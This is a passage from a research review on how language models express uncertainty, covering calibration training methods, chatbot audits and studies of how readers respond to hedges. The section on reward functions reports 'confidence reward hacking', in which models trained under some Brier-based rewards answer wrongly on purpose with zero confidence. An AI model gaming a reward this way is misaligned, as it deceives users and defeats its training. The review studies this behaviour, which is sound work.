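*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B was well calibrated after training on example answers, but that reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization (DPO) on the same data made its calibration worse. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. For trivia and school mathematics, the rejected reply in this experiment was always an empty string, so the model could learn from these pairs to prefer an answer to silence, but not to prefer a right answer to a wrong one. Ordinary preference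 data might have had a different effect.

The result also depends on when researchers measure confidence. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. One learned from worked solutions by a stronger model, one from rewards for correct answers, and one by distillation, in which the stronger model guides each token of the weaker model's own attempts. The researchers first used token probabilities to predict, before any reasoning, which problems each version would solve. They then had each version attempt every problem many times and take a majority vote, either among all its attempts or among the most confident tenth:

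| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all attempts | Accuracy, most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Worked solutions | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Rewards for correct answers | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After training with rewards, the model's initial confidence tended to be higher on problems it went on to fail. Yet its confidence over a complete solution was the only one that clearly helped select better answers. A single calibration score for the model would hide this difference. The study covers only mathematics and token probabilities, so it does not show which kind of training produces better hedges.

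Some of the lost calibration may be easy to restore. Moon cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which models trained on human preferences looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted a single temperature setting. Adjusting the temperature can correct general overconfidence, but it cannot help much when a model is nearly as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, as with the post-trained models that Huang and colleagues studied.

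### Fine-tuning on hedged replies

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge according to their own consistency. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, does not require the correct answers. It builds the training data from the model's own replies:

1. The model answers each question ten times.
2. A second model checks how many of the other replies contradict each answer. The share that do not is the answer's confidence.
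3. A table converts the confidence into a hedge. For example, 0.4 to 0.55 becomes "possible", 0.55 to 0.7 becomes "likely" and anything above 0.9 becomes "certain".
4. Another language model works the hedge into the answer, or a template adds it at the end, as in "It is likely."

The original model then trains on these hedged replies. If half of its replies to a question name one director and the rest name various others, the training data will contain about the same mix of names, each with its own hedge. The model should therefore learn to hedge without changing its answers.

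The researchers used 5,654 PopQA questions and tested the models on others. These are the cMFG scores:

| Model | Plain prompt | Request to hedge | Trained, hedge in sentence | Trained, hedge at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The trained models were tested with the plain prompt, so they hedged without being asked to, unlike the models in most studies. The best scores are only slightly above the 0.75 that a model could get by sounding half certain about everything. But OLMo 2 13B's hedges ranged from "impossible" to "certain". The improvement also transferred to two other sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where the same model scored 0.76 and 0.77.

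Generating the data took 15 hours, and training each model took about 2.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor. After training, the model needs to generate only one answer to produce a hedge. With hedges in the sentence, OLMo 2 13B's accuracy fell modestly, from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA and from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions. Simply asking for hedges in the prompt gave a higher accuracy of 48.0% on Natural Questions. That prompt may have had an advantage, because the grading accepted any reply that mentioned a correct answer, and longer replies can mention more than one answer.

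A model can score well on faithfulness and still give unhelpful replies. On PopQA, OLMo 2 13B called 34% of its own answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that it was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley. The hedge fits the model's low confidence, but it gives the user the name of someone who probably didn't direct the film. "I don't know" would be clearer. "Impossible" is also too strong for an unstable answer, since one of many competing guesses may be right. Eikema and colleagues also trained the model with a different list of hedges, including "maybe" and "good chance", and the score was about the same, so the wording could be improved without losing faithfulness.

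The method improves faithful calibration but does not correct confident mistakes. Eikema and colleagues did not measure factual calibration. They also tested only short answers, nearly all of which made a single claim, so it is unclear whether a model trained this way could hedge the right parts of a long reply.

### Rewards for honest confidence

A model can learn factual calibration if its reward depends on both its answer and its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues (2025) proposed a method of this type called RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence c. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is

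p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero when the stated confidence c equals the true probability p of being right, and it reduces the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating p. If it has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating either 90% or 30% gives 0.27. When c = p, the average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

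The point for a right answer is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest model with a 60% chance of being right would expect −0.24. It could get zero by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating no confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards on reading questions, some of which lacked a relevant passage. These are its accuracies:

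| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers minus Brier penalty (as in RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers minus twice the penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty makes it worthwhile for the model to answer wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. As expected from the theory, the model lost proportionally more accuracy on hard questions than on easy ones. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. The same reward did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another, so a developer who tested on only one dataset could easily miss the problem.

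Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Stating a confidence of 0.6 is like agreeing to answer under every threshold below 0.6 and to abstain under every higher one. RLCR's reward is a weighted average of the model's scores across all thresholds, with more weight on the lenient ones. Changing the weights can raise or lower the penalty for overconfidence. In most of the experiments, models trained with a higher penalty were less overconfident. One reward near the cautious end reduced accuracy on easy problems in a mathematics set from 53% to 33%, although in theory it gave no incentive to answer wrongly.

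RLCR improves average calibration, but it may not help a user tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, used RLCR to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, did not rise. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder test than on an easier one, while average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

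The researchers trace this to how the models answered before training, when Qwen3-8B and two others stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only statements that a model produces, so a model that almost never says "30%" has little chance to learn when 30% would be right. It can still lower its average error by moving between a few high values.

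Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of training on examples before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers set each reply's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the reply's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 20 of 50 attempts, the right replies get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. These targets average 0.4 over all 50 replies, which matches the success rate. The researchers select equal numbers of replies at each level of confidence. They use wrong replies only to teach low confidence, so the model does not learn to imitate the reasoning in them.

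Five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR, achieved better calibration and discrimination with this extra stage, at similar accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested them on 16 benchmarks, which included general reasoning as well as mathematics, so the benefit transferred beyond the training subject. The gains are in factual calibration, and neither study measured whether the stated numbers also matched how stable the models' answers were. Neither study trained the models to express confidence in words.

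### Training a model to follow a threshold

Training can also teach a model to abstain when its chance of being right is too low. A simple method uses a fixed penalty for wrong answers, but the model may not learn to abstain exactly when doing so would earn more reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics. Below a critical penalty, the model kept answering most of the problems on which abstaining would have earned more. At four times that penalty, it abstained even on problems it had always solved before training. The model was also learning to solve more problems, so answering could become the better choice while it was still learning when to abstain. In one run with a low penalty, its accuracy when it answered rose from 71% to 79% within 40 training steps.

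A fixed penalty also sets a single level of caution, and prompting alone rarely makes models follow a threshold set by the user. Wu and colleagues had earlier tried to train a model to follow such a threshold, but it made errors at about the same rate whatever threshold the prompt contained.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a mathematical reason for this failure. The training method, GRPO, generates several replies to each prompt and compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose half of the replies are wrong and half abstain. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong reply scores −1 and an abstention scores 0. At 0.9, a wrong reply scores −9 and an abstention still scores 0. GRPO turns both pairs of rewards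 into −1 and +1, so the model can't learn from the larger penalty that the threshold matters.

Their method, RLEC, subtracts the average but leaves out the division, so the two errors in the example become −0.5 and −4.5. The largest penalties can then dominate training, so RLEC gradually scales down the rewards at high thresholds. By the end of training, a right answer at a threshold of 0.9 earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9, so the model should still answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 90%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses this smaller scale from the start. He and colleagues found that doing so can make it harder for a model to learn when to abstain.

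He and colleagues trained models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics and reading questions. When the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. These are averages over eight benchmarks, including science exams and factual questions unlike those in the training data, so the skill partly transferred. Models trained with the earlier methods hardly responded to the threshold.

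The trained model still took too many risks. When asked to give only answers that were at least 90% likely to be right, it was right 81% of the time. RLEC therefore lets users adjust the model's caution but doesn't guarantee the accuracy they ask for. It links abstention more closely to factual accuracy but, like the penalty it is based on, gives the model no reason to hedge.

A reward for abstaining may also need to depend on why the information is thin. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a model 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if it correctly explains what is missing. If the question has an answer, the model loses 1 point for saying "I don't know" but gets no penalty for a wrong answer. These rewards should encourage a model to ask for a dog's weight before giving a dose of prednisone. But they would also teach it to guess an obscure person's birthday,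 because that question has an answer even if the model has never learned it.

### Rewriting hedges after the answer

Developers can also correct the wording of a finished answer without retraining the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes a system that first estimates how confident the answer sounds, or takes a confidence estimate from token probabilities or repeated answers. It then adjusts this estimate with a simple curve fitted to earlier answers known to be right or wrong. Finally, it looks up hedges that convey the adjusted confidence and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. If answers that sound 90% certain are right only 65% of the time, the system might replace "almost certainly" with "likely".

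The researchers built the list of hedges in advance. They collected phrases from several commercial models, inserted each one into various statements, and had language models rate how confident the results sounded. The list includes each phrase's average rating and how much its ratings varied, so the system can choose between two hedges with the same average by how consistently they are understood. However, the ratings come from models, and human readers may disagree more.

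The system reduced calibration error by up to 58% on three sets of questions, with answers from five model families. It also improved the researchers' measure of faithfulness by up to 66%, but that measure compares an answer's wording with its correctness, so it is another measure of factual calibration. Factual and faithful calibration can conflict, because hedging a wrong answer that the model gives consistently improves factual calibration but worsens faithful calibration.

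Both figures are the best results on the kinds of questions used to fit the curve. A curve fitted to one subject may give misleading hedges in another where the model is right more or less often. Moon similarly found that a confidence adjustment for abstention based on TriviaQA worked poorly on PopQA. A developer using this system in a general chatbot would need to check it separately on each major type of question.

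## Chatbots in use and how readers take their hedges

People who use a chatbot rarely ask it to hedge, and they usually see only one answer to a question. Auditors ask commercial chatbots everyday questions and check the replies to learn what such users get. Other researchers show chatbot answers to members of the public and measure whether hedges change what they believe and do.

### Audits of commercial chatbots

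Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, is the British fact-checking charity's first report on the reliability of chatbots. Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then assessed several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 of these questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

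Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. A handful of answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

A hedge would not fix all of these problems. An outdated figure needs a date, or a warning that it may have changed. A rule that applies only in England needs the words "in England", and putting "probably" in front of it would not help a reader in Scotland.

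The consumer organisation Which? found similar omissions in travel advice, where chatbots presented conditional rules as absolute. Copilot wrongly told users that they are always entitled to a full refund if a flight is cancelled or delayed. ChatGPT called travel insurance mandatory for visits to Schengen countries, although the law requires it only for people travelling on a visa.

Omissions can be more common than errors. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, tested models on questions about voting in US elections. It found that 12% of responses could have misled users in a way that affected their ability to vote. Another 16% were accurate but left out something important, such as a deadline. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong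 date for Election Day.

Of these audits, one on health comes closest to describing how certain the answers sounded. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that researchers collected 250 answers from five chatbots, including Gemini, Grok and Meta AI, and rated 30% somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. The answers consistently sounded confident and contained few caveats, and the chatbots refused to answer only twice. If good and bad answers sounded equally confident, readers could not have told them apart by tone.

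The form of the question made a large difference, with open-ended questions producing 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. Research on hedging relies mostly on short factual questions, so it may miss the open-ended ones on which chatbots give their worst medical advice.

### What an audit can't measure

An audit compares a chatbot's wording with the facts, so it can detect poor factual calibration but not unfaithful wording. A chatbot that confidently recommends a useless supplement may be guessing, or it may recommend the same one every time because the claim is common in its training text. An auditor who sees one answer can't tell which.

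Full Fact's daily repeats come closer to measuring intrinsic confidence, but the answers can vary for reasons other than doubt within the model. Suppose a chatbot gives the current figure for a benefit on 50 days out of 70 and an old figure on the other 20. The 71% share looks like sampling consistency, but the chatbot may have found different web pages on different days, or its developer may have updated the model. To measure the model's doubt, a researcher would have to ask the question many times while the system and its search results stayed the same.

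Full Fact's "transparency" criterion covers whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty, cites good sources, acknowledges its limits and separates fact from opinion. A chatbot that hedged perfectly could therefore still do badly on it because of poor citations.

### Developers' rules

Developers also publish rules about uncertainty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, outlines the February 2025 version. In that version, "Express uncertainty" and the rule about stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions when appropriate are both guidelines, which are defaults that the context of a conversation can easily override. The rules against lying and factual errors rank higher.

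Models released under this rule behaved very differently, in ways a reader could not have predicted from the rule. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered nearly every question and GPT-5-mini declined most of them, although OpenAI released both after February 2025. In the tests by Tao and colleagues, GPT-5's wording was a poor guide to its accuracy even when the prompt asked for hedges.

These tests do not prove that the models broke the rule. Tao and colleagues asked for an answer of at most one sentence, and a model might treat this limit as a reason to leave out a default caveat. When OpenAI released the 2025 version, it published early results on how well its models followed the Spec's principles, and reported both progress and room for improvement. A general score for following the Spec would not show whether a model hedges the right answers. To show that, a developer would have to report how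 often hedged and unhedged answers are wrong.

### Routine disclaimers

A chatbot can also add the same caveat to every answer. The test materials in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) include two answers to a question about the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct answer gives a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the incorrect one gives 500 mg. Both end with the same advice to consult a healthcare professional. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't help the reader notice that one dose is five times too high.

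A disclaimer on answers that the model knows well also makes the hedges on its doubtful answers less informative. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and readers cannot tell a routine caveat from a real one. The table shows what a reader could learn from three styles of hedging:

| Style | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Hedged answers that are wrong | Unhedged answers that are wrong |
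|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges mostly doubtful answers | 15 | 5 | 75% | 6% |
| Adds caveats to 40 more right answers | 15 | 45 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Hedges everything | 20 | 80 | 20% | none left |

The chatbot in the second row hedges the same 15 wrong answers as in the first, but a hedged answer has a 25% chance of being wrong instead of 75%. In the third row, readers can learn from a hedge only how often the chatbot is wrong overall. The unhedged answers in the second row are also less reliable than those in the first, because the chatbot hedges many more of its right answers.

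Specific wording can reduce this problem. A chatbot can put "Check the dose with a pharmacist" under every medical answer without readers mistaking it for doubt about a particular answer, as long as the chatbot uses different words when it is unsure of the dose. The health audit found few caveats of any kind, so chatbots do not always add too many.

### What readers infer from an ordinary answer

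Without a useful hedge, readers have to judge an answer by its content and style. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well they do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In the experiments, 301 people in the United States judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o-mini. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants could not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

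The table gives AUROC scores for how well the models' confidence and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones when the models explained their answers in their usual style.

| Model | Model's confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also tended to overestimate how often the models were right. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and people used to better answers would have expected more. But a general overestimate would not lower the AUROC, so it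 cannot explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose with each increase in stated certainty, and also with the length of the explanation. However, readers were no better at recognising errors with long explanations (AUROC 0.54) than with replies that gave only the answer and a statement of confidence (0.57). A long explanation can therefore counteract a hedge by making the answer more convincing without making it easier to assess.

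Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot that hedges faithfully by keeping only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-probability answer. For all three models, readers' estimates in this subset were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is the most direct evidence that faithful wording would help readers judge answers, though the researchers produced the match by selecting data afterwards, not by having a chatbot choose its own words.

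In the multiple-choice experiments, the same participants also chose an answer themselves after seeing the model's. Matching the model's wording to its confidence did not make these choices more accurate, apparently because most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer.

### Hedges when readers can check

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. They could use the internet or any other source. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers chose the questions so that half of the AI's answers were wrong.

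One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The last group had no AI. The study measured desire to use the system on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Final answer right | Desire to use the system |
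|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by about nine percentage points but also made them less willing to use the system. The smaller changes with impersonal hedges could be due to chance. People without the AI did best, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time and 93% of them searched the internet, compared with only 19% of those who saw unhedged AI answers.

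Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for product designers, cites this experiment in favour of first-person hedges. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and recommends testing them with users. The warning is justified, because the evidence for preferring first-person hedges to impersonal ones is weak. The two groups differed significantly in their desire to use the system, but not in agreement or accuracy. When Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, agreement fell from 84.7% to 70.9% with impersonal hedges and from 79.5% to 73.4% with first-person hedges, and the latter drop was not significant.

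Readers reacted much more sharply in an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who varied the phrase that introduced the answer to a trivia question. These are some of the results:

| Phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
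| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, though the gap between the top and bottom of the table is not. "I'm not sure" was also among the chat models' most frequent hedges, with 2,338 uses in the researchers' tests, compared with 748 for "I'm not entirely sure".

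If readers ignore nearly every answer that begins this way, the hedge works much like "I don't know" and loses the main advantage Yona and colleagues see in hedging over abstaining. Milder hedges might preserve that advantage. In the medical experiment, people agreed with more than 70% of the hedged answers, but they had to choose yes or no, and even the group without the AI matched the system's answer 58% of the time.

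### Confidence labels and sources

A chatbot can also show its confidence outside the text of the answer. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of labetalol. The answer was either right or wrong. It came with one of five indicators or with none:

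- a label for high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- icons for sources together with confident or doubtful wording

People shown an indicator of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Ratings for correct and incorrect answers also differed by 0.15. The effect of confidence was statistically clear but small, and most people thought even the low-confidence answers were fairly accurate. The type of indicator made little difference. People trusted answers with labels or source icons slightly more than those with percentages, and they often rated answers with an indicator no differently from answers without one.

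Once the researchers told participants whether the answer was correct, the kind of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust or on the overall impression of the chatbot. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

Indicators could still be useful despite this result, because someone who has just learned the correct answer no longer needs them. In ordinary use, people often act before they find out whether the chatbot was right, so first impressions matter most. The small size of the first effect is a better reason to doubt that these indicators help much.

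Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after a display of high confidence and 0.41 points after a display of low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors do particular damage and suggest that designers err on the side of low confidence. But people who saw high confidence probably began with more trust, so their trust had further to fall. The extra fall of about 0.15 points is similar to the amount by which high confidence had raised perceived accuracy. Expressing low confidence in every answer would also bring back the problem with routine disclaimers.

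Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest that the indicators had so little effect partly because people understood percentages differently. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer. Someone who reads "85%" that way may skip a check that the number should have prompted.

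In a survey of 1,000 American users, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice, and 59% said the same of everyday questions such as recipes. Yet respondents reported that asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of their least common ways of checking an answer. They more often searched online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. Kim and colleagues found that such self-reports can overstate how much people check. Their participants reported using the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, depending on the group, but clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the link titles as using the sources.

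Citations are a poor substitute for hedges if the chatbot cites the wrong sources. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked several chatbots to identify and cite news articles. The chatbots answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to FlowingData's *Testing citation skills and overconfidence of AI chatbots* (2025).

### Better judgement or less trust?

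Supporters of hedging argue that it helps people rely on a chatbot when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Critics can reply that hedges make people trust all answers less, including correct ones. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced reliance on wrong answers but also led people to reject more of the right ones. Researchers have to measure reliance on right and wrong answers separately to decide between the two views.

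In the medical experiment, half of the AI's answers were right, so the overall rates of agreement and accuracy give a rough estimate of how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Without hedges, they accepted about 95% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones. With first-person hedges, they accepted about 98% and 52%. These figures are approximate because the published rates are estimates from a statistical model, but Kim and colleagues also attribute the gain in accuracy to less reliance on wrong answers. A general loss of trust would have reduced acceptance of the right answers as well.

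The hedges seem to have produced this improvement by prompting people to check answers. They carried no information about which answers were wrong, because the researchers had assigned them at random. In the first-person group, people searched the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Their accuracy was about the same on both (76% and 74%), so the hedges may have made them more careful throughout the task. If so, even a poorly calibrated chatbot could help its users by hedging now and then, at least until they learned to ignore the hedges.

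Whether doubt helps also depends on what the reader can do instead. Rejecting a hedged answer improves the result only if

chance that the reader's alternative is right > chance that the hedged answer is right

In the medical experiment, people working without the AI were right 74% of the time, while the AI was right on 50% of the questions, so participants had good reason to distrust it. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants had little else to go on. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, and the model's would have been right 39%. They could have learned from a faithful hedge that an answer was shaky, but rejecting that answer would still have left them slightly worse off. Both studies found that hedges affect readers' confidence. They differ on whether this improves decisions, largely because only the medical experiment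 gave readers a good alternative to the model's answer.

The 2026 experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared displays that showed a model's uncertainty at different levels of detail. People who saw uncertainty marked for individual tokens agreed with the AI more often, and were more confident in their own answers, than people who saw it marked for relations. The level of detail did not significantly change how well their confidence tracked whether the AI was right. Perhaps the more detailed marking makes an answer look more carefully checked, as a longer explanation does.

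These experiments were also short, about 20 minutes for the medical one and about six for the one with confidence indicators. Someone who uses the same chatbot for months might learn that it is usually wrong when it says "I'm not sure", or that it says so before every answer. Either lesson could affect how they respond to a hedge more than whether the chatbot says "I'm not sure" or "it's not clear".
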